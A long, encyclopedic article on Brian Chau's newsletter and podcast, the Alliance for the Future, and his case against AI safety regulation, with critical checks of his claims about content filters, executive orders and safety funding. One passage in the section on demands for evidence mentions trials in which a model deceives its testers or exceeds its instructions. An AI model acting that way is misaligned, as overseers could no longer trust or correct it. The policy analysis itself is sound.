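# From the New World: Brian Chau's Substack and his campaign against AI safety regulation

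## The newsletter, the podcast and Alliance for the Future

*From the New World* is a Substack newsletter and podcast by Brian Chau, a Canadian writer and former machine learning engineer who trained in mathematics. Chau first wrote about political theory and American bureaucracy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he wrote increasingly about artificial intelligence (AI), and he became known for arguing that laws meant to make AI safe are a greater danger than AI itself. In March 2024 he helped launch Alliance for the Future, a Washington advocacy group that took this argument to lawmakers. He served as its executive director but no longer holds that post.

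In the debate Chau joined, AI safety means research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control over it. Effective altruism is a movement whose members decide where to give money and what careers to pursue by estimating how much good each option would do. Some of its donors fund AI safety work. Accelerationism here means the view that companies and researchers should develop AI as fast as possible with few legal limits. Its online movement is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

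### From political theory to AI

Chau shares the record for the youngest Canadian to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 200 Brian Chau on AI Pluralism* (2023). When Jim Rutt interviewed him for that podcast in September 2023, Chau was still writing software for a living and posting in his spare time. He had also contributed to Tablet Magazine. An earlier appearance on the show was about propaganda and populism, which suggests that he focused on those subjects before AI.

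Chau first published the newsletter at a Substack address that used the name "cactus" and later moved it to a domain that matches its current title. Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters, still listed it under the old name in September 2025. The entry includes the motto "See the world as it is, not as you wish it to be", which, according to Rutt's notes, sums up Chau's political philosophy.

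In 2023 Chau was also writing a separate newsletter, AI Pluralism, about how language models would affect politics, the press and culture. "Pluralism" here roughly means that many AI systems with different outlooks should coexist, so that no single company or government sets the opinions of all of them. Alliance for the Future stated the idea most plainly in its 2024 manifesto, which calls for "a plurality of ideologically diverse machine learning models".

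The Rutt interview, six months before the Alliance's launch, covered some twenty topics and shows how wide the project was at first. Regulation was only one of them, as was "nanny rails", a mocking name for the restrictions that companies build into their chatbots. The two men also discussed the "horseless carriage fallacy", the habit of picturing a new technology as an old one with a part missing, and AI as "a million dumb people", an image closer to cheap and plentiful labour than to a single superior mind. Other topics included Rutt's own script-writing software, the invention of a fake political party, and whether AI could give more power to people on the periphery. One of Chau's essays from the time is titled *AI Threatens Legacy Press Because They Rely on Style Over Substance*. The worry is presumably that a chatbot can copy a house style for almost nothing, which leaves a newspaper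 that draws its authority from style with little to sell.

By early 2024 Chau was also writing about AI in the main newsletter, in a much angrier tone. In February, after Google's image generator had embarrassed the company in public, *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* went through Google's technical paper on its Gemini model. Chau argued that Google had deliberately trained the model towards "far-left ideology", and that the paper showed a direct link to President Biden's executive order on AI. The post combined his older interest in bureaucracy with his newer one in machine learning, and the Alliance's manifesto soon repeated the post's central claim about the order.

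Chau's readership is hard to estimate. The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, called *From the New World* "a popular newsletter on Artificial Intelligence" in its author biography of him, and the Alliance's biography of him uses the same phrase for AI Pluralism. Neither biography gives a subscriber count.

### The podcast

The podcast is the larger body of work, at least in hours. Play Podcasts' listing for *From the New World*, which runs up to June 2025, has 118 episodes. Most last between one and three hours. The shortest of the recent ones is the 20-minute announcement of the Alliance, and the longest is a compilation of interviews with the political writer Richard Hanania, at five hours and 46 minutes.

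Chau's podcast guests include the economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan and the economics blogger Noah Smith. Guests from the technology industry include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, his colleagues Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, Substack's chief executive Chris Best, and Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread through economies, discussed competition with China, and Oliver Giesecke discussed how government employees use AI. Other episodes, on arguments for the existence of God and the evolution of envy, have nothing to do with technology.

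A third group comes from the American "new right". It includes Hanania, the publisher Jonathan Keeperman (who goes by Lomez) and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who argues for replacing American democracy with something closer to a monarchy. Chau recorded his interviews with Yarvin in 2022 and 2023, took them down while he was working in Washington, and put them back up in May 2025 as a single five-hour episode. He wrote that they were among the episodes listeners most often asked him to restore. He did not explain why he had removed them, though they could obviously have hurt an advocate who needed meetings with legislators of both parties.

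Chau's choice of guests followed his career fairly closely. In April 2024, the month after the Alliance's launch, he interviewed the physicist and AI entrepreneur Steve Hsu about chatbots that make things up, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation about "the closing of American AI", and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute about modernizing governments. The notes to all three episodes linked to the Alliance and gave Chau's email address there. Chau released no new episodes between 9 May and 5 August 2024, during the fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In 2025 the podcast moved back towards political theory and the new right.

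The episode that bears most directly on Chau's policy work is a 47-minute conversation with Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. It came out on 17 April 2024 under the title "AI is Already Highly Regulated", and Ball argues that existing rules already bind the people who build and use AI. Fraud law, for example, still applies when a chatbot writes the letters. People who call for AI laws often assume that the technology operates in a legal vacuum. If Ball is right, a new statute would add to existing rules, and anyone who proposes one would have to name a harm that present law misses.

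The episode's notes list an essay on how to regulate AI, from the policy quarterly National Affairs, as further reading. The Alliance's manifesto similarly argues that governments should ban harmful acts and leave the tools alone. This position is most persuasive for familiar harms such as fraud and identity theft, which courts and police already have procedures to handle. It is much less persuasive for the harms that AI safety researchers fear most, because punishing someone after a catastrophe does little good. Ball returned in January 2025 for an episode called "DEI Comes for AI in Texas" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

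### Alliance for the Future

Chau announced the Alliance on 12 March 2024, in a podcast episode with Perry Metzger, its co-founder and chairman. Its manifesto describes "a coalition of entrepreneurs, technologists, and policy experts" formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". The Alliance promises to inform journalists and lawmakers about AI's benefits and to fight new agencies and licensing schemes, which it sees as a way for established firms to shut out competitors. It also presents AI as a question of free speech and national security, and asks for support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

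The group is a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the US tax code that covers "social welfare" organizations. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, while an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), may spend only a limited share of its effort on lobbying. It may also take some part in election campaigns, as long as that is not its main activity, whereas a 501(c)(3) may not support candidates at all. In exchange, donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. The group does not have to identify its donors publicly.

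The Alliance has used that last freedom. In its manifesto, it asks readers for donations but names no funder. This is legal and common among advocacy groups, but it is awkward because the Alliance also complains there about "a well-funded opposition" with "billions of dollars in backing". Readers can look up much of the funding for AI safety groups, which Chau has written about at length, but they can't learn from the manifesto who funds his own organization.

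Alliance for the Future's *About Us* shows who was involved as of March 2026:

| Person | Role at the Alliance | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Perry Metzger | Chairman of the board | Computer scientist and consultant; runs an AI startup that has not yet gone public with its plans |
| Jon Askonas | Board member | Assistant professor of politics at the Catholic University of America; senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation |
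| Guillaume Verdon | Board member | A founder of e/acc; founder and chief executive of Extropic, an AI hardware startup |
| Van Lindberg | Distinguished scholar | Intellectual property lawyer who specializes in computing |
| Neil Siefring | Senior fellow | Former senior staffer in the US House of Representatives |
| Brian Chau | Alumnus, former executive director | Mathematics and machine learning |

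Verdon's seat is a documented link between the Alliance and accelerationism, but the Alliance does not necessarily hold every view associated with e/acc. Askonas, for example, writes about technology and philosophy for The New Atlantis, a journal that has long published on the moral limits of technology, and he has appeared on the podcast more than once to discuss propaganda and theology.

The new group gave Chau new public standing and brought him scrutiny. In 2024 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, published *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*. It reported that he had repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country", had referred to single women as "leftover", and had joked about a Black president of Harvard as an "affirmative action hire". Most of the remarks came from social media and had no connection with AI.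 The exception was a January 2024 post about deepfakes, in which Chau wrote that "George Floyd was a deepfake" and called Floyd a "domestic abuser", a claim Transformer says is false. Chau did not respond to its request for comment.

The same article objected to his interviews with Yarvin and Hanania, and accused the Alliance of making false claims about SB 1047. Only the accusation about SB 1047 bears on the quality of his policy arguments, and it needs checking against the text of the bill. The other charges matter because an advocacy group depends on its director's credibility, and Chau had gained some by then. Politico had featured him several times, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had endorsed him. Transformer added that nothing suggested Politico or Thierer knew about the remarks.

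### After the directorship

The Alliance gives no date or reason for Chau's departure and names no successor. Metzger, the chairman, is the most senior person on its team page, which still describes the organization as "new" two years after its launch.

Other sources narrow down the date of his departure somewhat. The Federalist's biography listed him as executive director in May 2024, and it is the latest dated byline with that title. On 1 October 2024 he still included the Alliance's donation page among the places to find him, next to an invitation to an "SB 1047 is Over Party". By 26 May 2025, when he restored the Yarvin interviews, he was writing of "my time in DC" in the past tense. He therefore probably left between those two dates, although he need not have left Washington and the job at the same time. Sidestack's entry still listed him as executive director in September 2025, but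 such directories tend to repeat whatever a writer last put in his profile, so it is much weaker evidence than the podcast note.

Chau kept writing about AI policy through the change of administration. In January 2025 he argued in Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, that the United States should make its foreign AI partnerships conditional on advancing American interests. The following month, From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* welcomed the vice president's address to the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vance had told delegates he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Chau wrote that the speech "exceeded all expectations". The vice president now backed the position Chau had gone to Washington to argue for. That may have made a small lobbying group seem less urgent, though Chau has not given this as his reason for leaving.

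That spring he recorded episodes on charter cities, postliberal political thought and the Natalism Conference, a gathering of people who want higher birth rates. The newsletter also ran a post titled *Why I Am Not a Pronatalist*. The most recent episode listed on Play Podcasts in May 2026 was a conversation about reasoning models with a guest who goes by Lumpenspace, dated 16 June 2025. The listing does not include written posts, so the newsletter may have continued after that date, but no dated post from 2026 confirms this.

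## Chau's case against regulating AI

Chau set out most of his case in March 2024, in the Alliance's manifesto and then in an interview on Richard Hanania's podcast for the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI). He argues that AI is a general method, like statistics, so governments cannot sensibly regulate it as one thing; that the law should punish harmful acts and leave the tools alone; that licensing protects established firms; that whoever controls AI controls speech; and that the fear that AI will cause human extinction rests on bad analogies. Only the claim about extinction concerns what regulation might prevent, so the rest of the case depends heavily on it. If the danger is real, regulation may be justified despite the drawbacks Chau describes.

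### Statistics, email and drunk driving

In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future calls AI "a process, not an object" and compares it to equations, programming languages and speech. The term covers everything from a simple method that one engineer could write in a night to the billion-dollar models behind ChatGPT. The Alliance expects nearly every company to use such methods within decades. It argues that licensing all of them would put officials inside every firm to check what software people download and what formulas they write down.

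This is a good argument against a law on "artificial intelligence" as such. It is weaker against the best-known safety proposals, which single out a few very large models. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market, and that its call covered "a very small pool" of systems. Size is a crude measure, since a small, efficient model may be as dangerous as a larger, older one, but a regulator can apply it without inspecting ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

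The Alliance would rather punish people who do harm than the makers of the tools they use. If someone writes a C++ program to defraud people, courts punish that person and not the inventors of C++. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), a submission on the Trump administration's planned AI policy, extends the argument to cars, noting that lawmakers banned drunk driving rather than cars. The Alliance suggests that the modern car industry might never have developed if courts had held carmakers liable for drunk drivers and bank robbers.

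Drunk driving is an odd example, because the law punishes drunk drivers even if they get home without hitting anyone, since waiting for a crash would be too late for the victim. Governments also license drivers and set safety standards for cars. Safety advocates want to act before harm occurs for the same reason, and they add that the usual remedies fail in their worst case. The threat of prison that may deter a fraudster has no effect on software that nobody controls any longer, and a court can't compensate victims if the damage bankrupts the developer or kills the people who would have sued. The value of prevention therefore depends on how large and how reversible the harm could be, and comparisons with email don't settle that.

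### Licences and established firms

The claim about licensing has a basis in ordinary economics, because compliance is largely a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over billions in revenue and a startup cannot. Chau quantifies the burden in a From the New World post replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which uncontrolled AI kills most of humanity by 2030. He cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart's estimate that complying with a single reporting rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security might take a business up to 1,140 hours. Dozens of such rules across tens of thousands of companies, Chau argues, would create a billion-dollar compliance industry and shut out new competitors.

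The multiplication doesn't work for the rule Chau chose, because the Bureau proposed it for developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters, and there are far fewer than tens of thousands of those. A duty that falls only on the biggest developers could give small ones an advantage. Chau's worry is still reasonable in the long run, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, and large firms can afford lobbyists to shape the details. The Alliance also accuses some companies of using safety fears to restrict competition. That may be true of some, but a rule that benefits an incumbent can still prevent harm.

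Nuclear power is the Alliance's main example of regulation stifling a technology. Its manifesto lists nuclear energy among technologies that the United States has banned "as a policy choice". This is false, because American reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. The 2025 submission makes the more defensible claim that rigid, fearful regulation nearly halted construction of new plants.

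### Speech and OpenAI's content filter

The Alliance calls AI "the Free Speech Issue of the Decade". It expects AI to be part of almost all social media, as well as research, manufacturing and defence, so that whoever decides what the models may write will decide much of what people can read. Its manifesto quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that a few West Coast companies should not control systems that will hold all human knowledge.

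The best objection is that a company editing its own product is not state censorship. A newspaper that rejects an article is exercising press freedom. Concentrated ownership may still be a problem, but it is one for competition policy, and limiting government power would not solve it. To use chatbot bias as an argument against government, Chau has to show that government helped cause it.

Chau made an early attempt at this case in an article for UnHerd (2022), a British opinion site, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. He accepted that the chatbot's left-wing lean might come partly from its training text, in which establishment sources are probably overrepresented. But he also blamed "explicit policies" that kept it from stating politically inconvenient facts, and he traced those policies to OpenAI's content filter.

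A filter of this kind is a classifier, a model that sorts text instead of writing it. People first label examples as harmless or as belonging to categories such as hateful, sexual or violent, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The model then scores new text from 0 to 1 in each category, roughly the estimated probability that the text belongs there. The operator picks a threshold for flagging text. If a sentence scores 0.8 for hate and 0.1 for violence, and the threshold for both is 0.5, the system flags it only for hate. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless sentences.

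Chau's main evidence was a passage from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the filter. The researchers filled sentence templates such as "X is selfish" with demographic groups to create hateful examples and with objects, such as a "black blanket", to create safe ones. Chau concluded that the filter would probably treat unflattering statistics about groups as hate. He mentioned the World Values Survey, in which Americans describe themselves as more self-interested than people elsewhere do.

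His quotation begins "We mitigate the issue" but leaves out what the issue was. An earlier version of the filter had given the bare phrase "black women." a high score for hate. The templates were used to correct this by teaching the model that neither a group's name nor a negative adjective is hateful alone, and that only the combination might be. This partly worked. After Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples, the filter's average score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a classifier finds the right texts without raising false alarms across all possible thresholds.

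So Chau quoted a method for reducing false alarms about minorities as if it were a method for suppressing facts about them. His worry has some basis, though. The templates treat any sentence that calls a group selfish as hateful, and a survey finding can be worded much the same way. The written policy should allow such a finding, since the researchers list neutral statements about group identity as acceptable, but a filter might still flag it in practice. Chau could have built a fair case on the researchers' admissions that the word "gay" may still raise a text's hate score, that some labelling decisions are subjective, and that such tools too often flag discussion of groups that are frequent targets of hate.

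The filter is also a poor explanation for ChatGPT's refusals. It only scores text, and an operator can use a high score to block a message, but the chat model itself writes the paragraphs explaining why it won't answer. It learned to do so in its own training, in which human raters preferred some answers to others. The OpenAI paper dates from August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. An indirect link is possible, because developers can use a classifier to clean training data, but Chau did not show one.

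Chau also found no government involvement. He thought none of the researchers behind the filter was an overt partisan, and he blamed discrimination law instead. His evidence was another paper with an OpenAI author, which called the legal concept of protected classes a useful starting point for thinking about bias. But researchers can borrow a legal category without the law requiring them to.

### Google's Gemini and President Biden's order

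Chau makes a more direct claim about Google's Gemini in the Alliance's manifesto, which states that Google's paper "directly references the Biden Executive Order on AI as motivating its content policies". But the passage it quotes is about how Google chose outside groups to test the model. Google picked them for expertise in areas including those in Biden's order, the White House's voluntary commitments on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. A related passage in HackerNoon's repost of the paper describes outside groups stress-testing the models on issues that include those in the White House commitments. Neither passage is about what Gemini may write or whom it should put in a picture.

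The order therefore seems to have influenced Google modestly, by helping to define which subjects were worth testing. Chau might fairly argue that testers who look for one kind of bias will push a company too far in the other direction, but that would be an inference, and the Alliance presented it as something Google had written. The manifesto also quotes an anonymous person close to Gemini's safety work, who told Pirate Wires that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. If this is accurate, Google's own priorities may be enough to explain the result.

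The order itself makes the claim harder to sustain, because it did not tell Google what its models should depict. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, and it consisted mainly of instructions to federal agencies. They had to write guidance on testing AI systems, study risks, and guard against discrimination when AI is used in areas such as housing and public benefits. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also classes the order as applying primarily to government. The order's main demand on companies was that developers of very large models tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the trained models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. This duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), or 10^23 for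 models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Chau went further in *Trump's AI vision*, a column he wrote for Blaze Media after Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, with a byline that still named him as the Alliance's executive director. He claimed that Google "openly stated it was adhering to the requirements" of Biden's order. He quoted no such statement, and the passage in the manifesto does not amount to one.

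The column also has a problem with dates. Chau describes an unnamed Google paper from "early 2023" that he says set out techniques for embedding left-leaning bias. Google first released its technical paper on the model, *Gemini* (2023), in December 2023, more than a month after Biden signed the order. If Chau meant that paper, he misdated it by most of a year. If he meant an earlier one, the order could not have influenced it.

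He also blames three tests that Google cites (WinoBias, RealToxicityPrompts and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) for "forced racial balancing" and says they probably caused Gemini's ahistorical images. All three are older than the order and test how models handle text. WinoBias, for instance, checks whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Chau gives no evidence that these tests caused the images, though a company can overcorrect by training its models to do well on such tests.

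Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a legal reference page. Chau had warned in his column that repeal alone would leave much of the order's work in place. An order in the Federal Register (2025) later that month required officials to review every policy, regulation and other agency action under the revoked one.

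### Ideological neutrality under President Trump

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed his own order on bias in AI, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which covers the AI models that agencies buy. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output, though the White House budget office may allow exceptions for national security systems. The advance text in the Federal Register (2025) cautions that government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace, but it justifies the order partly by citing a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races.

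An Associated Press report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), called the order the first explicit attempt by the US government to shape AI's ideological behaviour. The think tank Brookings warned in *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) that the administration's ideological expectations would threaten free speech.

Neither Chau nor the Alliance appears to have commented on the order, though their argument against Biden's order seems to apply to it at least as well. Chau treated a list of subjects for outside testers as government influence on speech, whereas Trump's order restricts what a model may write if its developer wants federal customers. A defender could answer that the government is only choosing what to buy, and that neutrality favours no party. But someone has to decide which answers are neutral, a difficulty Chau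 also raised about OpenAI's definition of hate.

In his column, Chau asked Trump to require agencies to publish all their feedback to AI developers, a safeguard that would expose pressure from either party. He also asked for explicit bans on datasets and metrics that enforce "equity standards". If he meant only the government's own standards, the request is consistent with his position on speech. If he meant to stop private developers from using such standards, he was asking the government to restrict research he disliked.

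### Extinction and the limits of AI progress

Chau told Hanania that he does not worry about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. According to the notes to Hanania's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), he thinks that many people who write about it rely on flawed analogies and know little about the underlying technology. In *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, a From the New World post from after the 2024 election, he writes that when he brought up published evidence of slowing progress at effective altruist conferences, people responded with hypotheticals such as "What if it becomes a new species?"

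Some of those analogies are bad, but the main argument doesn't need them. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot reliably tell what goals it has acquired. If such a system became better than people at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to correct it. One can doubt any of these steps, but an observed case of extinction would arrive too late to be a reasonable standard of evidence. Chau himself relies on analogies, including ones to C++, email, railroads and antibiotics.

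Chau's more substantial argument is that AI progress will slow. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, an essay he wrote soon after GPT-4's release, predicts that AI will follow an S-curve, with rapid gains that taper off as the field matures. Much of the past improvement came from switching to chips that do many calculations at once and to code written specially for them. Developers can make that switch only once, and after that they have to buy more hardware, at steeply rising cost. Chau cites an industry estimate of about $300 million to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and about $30 billion for one ten times larger. He gave a less than 5% chance that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, would exist by 2043.

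When Brian Chau posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that a slowdown was "entirely possible, perhaps even likely", but that human-level AI within a few years was also a serious possibility. The reader argued that safety work had to cover both cases, and was concentrating on the fast one because it was more dangerous and more neglected. This reply is strong because it does not depend on Chau being wrong. A small chance of a very large loss can justify precautions, and an S-curve may level off only after AI has become dangerous. Chau's forecast was also too low. He advised economists to assume capabilities close to those of 2023, but by late 2026 AI systems were far better at programming, mathematics and long independent tasks.

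### The Alliance's demand for evidence

In its 2025 submission, Alliance for the Future said that extreme scenarios, such as AI becoming an uncontrollable threat to human existence, "are not backed by evidence". It dismissed much AI safety research as "rigged experiments" by a tiny group. It said regulators should wait for real-world experience of problems.

The submission doesn't name these experiments or explain how anyone rigged them, so readers cannot check the charge. The Alliance also concedes that AI is at an early stage and that people can "only speculate, often likely inaccurately", about the risks. That uncertainty is as good a reason to doubt confident forecasts of safety as forecasts of disaster, including the Alliance's own claim that the benefits "dramatically outweigh" the dangers.

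Waiting for experience makes more sense for misuse, meaning harm people do with AI, than for loss of control. Fraud and hacking usually come in many separate cases, and lawmakers can learn from the early ones. But they would learn little from even a long record of such cases about whether people could lose control of an AI system. Smaller failures in controlled trials, such as a model deceiving its testers or exceeding its instructions, would be more useful evidence. The Alliance dismisses the research that includes such trials, and it doesn't say what result would change its position.

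## The dispute over effective altruist money and the Center for AI Policy's bill

In the spring of 2024, Chau argued in The Federalist that a few rich people had paid to bring the fear of extinction from AI to Washington. His article, *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, reuses a passage from *Thou Shalt Not Censor Thought*, a From the New World post. There he argued that government may police what people send each other but should leave alone the AI tools they use for their own thinking.

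The strongest version of the claim is that one funder can distort AI policy without any conspiracy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It funds think tanks, fellowships and research groups whose members believe AI may kill everyone. Some of them draft rules, and others take jobs in the agencies that would enforce them. If one funder supports most of the specialists in a new field, lawmakers who ask for expert advice will keep hearing the view that funder prefers, whatever voters think.

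### Grants, donations and a government appointment

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. A good deal of its giving went to policy work. It gave the RAND Corporation $2.5 million, which RAND's president put towards technology policy training and research. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records $11.5 million over two years for a single think tank. Open Philanthropy also paid the salaries of Horizon Institute fellows in the Defense Department, the State Department and the congressional committees that handle AI.

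Chau wrote that Moskovitz met Biden after spending "over $50 million on electing him", and called this "direct pay for play", but he gave no source for the figure. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, cites the campaign finance database OpenSecrets for the narrower claim that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. A meeting after a large donation shows access, but pay for play requires an exchange, and Chau doesn't say what Moskovitz got in return. The same outlet reported that Horizon was paying staff in the offices of one Democratic senator and two Republicans, which suggests a broader effort to gain influence than the alliance with "leftist issues groups" that Chau describes.

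Chau's example of an ally in government is Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue human interests. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had funded the center. Christiano's job at the institute was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. The institute had no power to license or ban anything, so Chau's claim that such appointments could impose the Center for AI Policy's bill "by fiat" doesn't follow.

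Chau also wrote that Christiano believes in a "50/50" chance that AI causes the extinction of all humanity. Christiano did use that figure on a podcast in 2023, but for "doom" in a looser sense. That April, he published *My views on "doom"* to separate the meanings people give the word. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, so his estimate for extinction in that period cannot have been higher. He gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly damages its future in the same period, which includes outcomes that most people survive.

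### Whether the money buys policy

Muehlhauser himself provides some of the best evidence that it does. He credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips, to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He thinks useful policy gets made this way, but a critic could quote the same sentence as an admission.

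If donors were trying to buy legislation from Congress, they had achieved little by May 2025. In an appeal for donations that month, Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, wrote that no federal law required AI developers to guard against existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Congress had spent much of the previous two years on two non-binding reports about AI, in which the word "existential" appeared only in footnotes dismissing the idea.

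AI safety funders may not have put much effort into lobbying. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former member of the Center's staff guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, or around $20 million of perhaps $800 million a year. The estimate is rough, partly because funders don't publish every grant, and its 90% range runs from 1% to 15%. Even at the top of that range, most of the money goes to other work. The estimate also leaves out the policy research and fellowships that worry Chau most.

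Donors' motives, such as Moskovitz's fears, can't change the result of an experiment that others can repeat. They matter more when readers have to take an expert's word, as with a forecast based on little data, and they affect which questions researchers study. Both are reasons to want research from people with other backers, and they apply equally to Chau's Alliance, whose manifesto names no donor.

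Some effective altruists suspect the same funders of the opposite bias. Readers who commented on the former staff member's post noted that Moskovitz stands to gain if certain AI companies do well, and that Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. They didn't doubt anyone's sincerity, but wondered whether these ties made the funders reluctant to pay for pressure on AI companies. If the same funders look biased both for and against the industry, their motives are a poor guide to whether their grantees are right.

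Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended its role to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying that government moves too slowly to build AI safeguards on its own and that "you don't necessarily want them [the companies] regulating themselves". Foundations have done similar work before. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, which funded an influential study of how to secure Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up.

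Berger also thinks philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but might not win half the vote. Chau would presumably cite this as support for his own case, since he objects to a minority using its wealth to make rules for everyone else. The usual answer, which works better for statutes than for appointments, is that donors can pay for a draft bill but elected politicians still have to pass it.

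### Money on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have rich backers too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million push against tougher AI laws through a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its supporters include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It planned to support friendly candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms and oppose those it saw as holding AI back.

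Leading the Future's launch sum alone was about five times the former staff member's guess for a year of direct AI safety advocacy. Coefficient Giving is far larger overall and was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but that includes major programmes in global health and animal welfare, whereas Leading the Future exists to influence elections. Ordinary lobbying is perhaps the fairest comparison for a group like the Center for AI Policy. By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta spent $24 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2024, while the Center needed $1.6 million a year for all its work.

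A commenter on *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a 2024 Politico report, complained that the reporter treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as possibly nefarious. The complaint is reasonable, but a lawmaker can easily see that a company lobbying them has an interest in avoiding regulation, and may not know that a think tank depends on one donor.

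### The model bill of April 2024

Chau's main example of what the money produces is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy published on 9 April 2024. It was a model bill, a draft that an advocacy group offers to lawmakers before anyone has introduced it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use part or all of it. Chau conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass.

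The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a head whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about extinction himself, went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*. He broadly defends its design and answers several critics, though not Chau. By his account, it sorted AI systems into four tiers:

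| Tier | Systems covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Initially, those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | Initially, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report on reaching 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
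| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The 10^24 FLOP threshold was low even then. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train by this estimate, just under the threshold. The Llama 3 model of the same size, which Meta released nine days after the bill, used about 15 trillion tokens and so roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for the medium tier. Biden's executive order asked for reports only from 10^26, a hundred times the Center's figure. Mowshowitz also thought the threshold was too low.

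Mowshowitz was more troubled by the permits. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would score each application, partly on the applicant's "reputation", so a company could follow every rule and still be refused. He thought this could become a way to deny Elon Musk a permit or lock out newcomers. Chau's side makes much the same objection to licensing in general, although Mowshowitz wants a licensing system.

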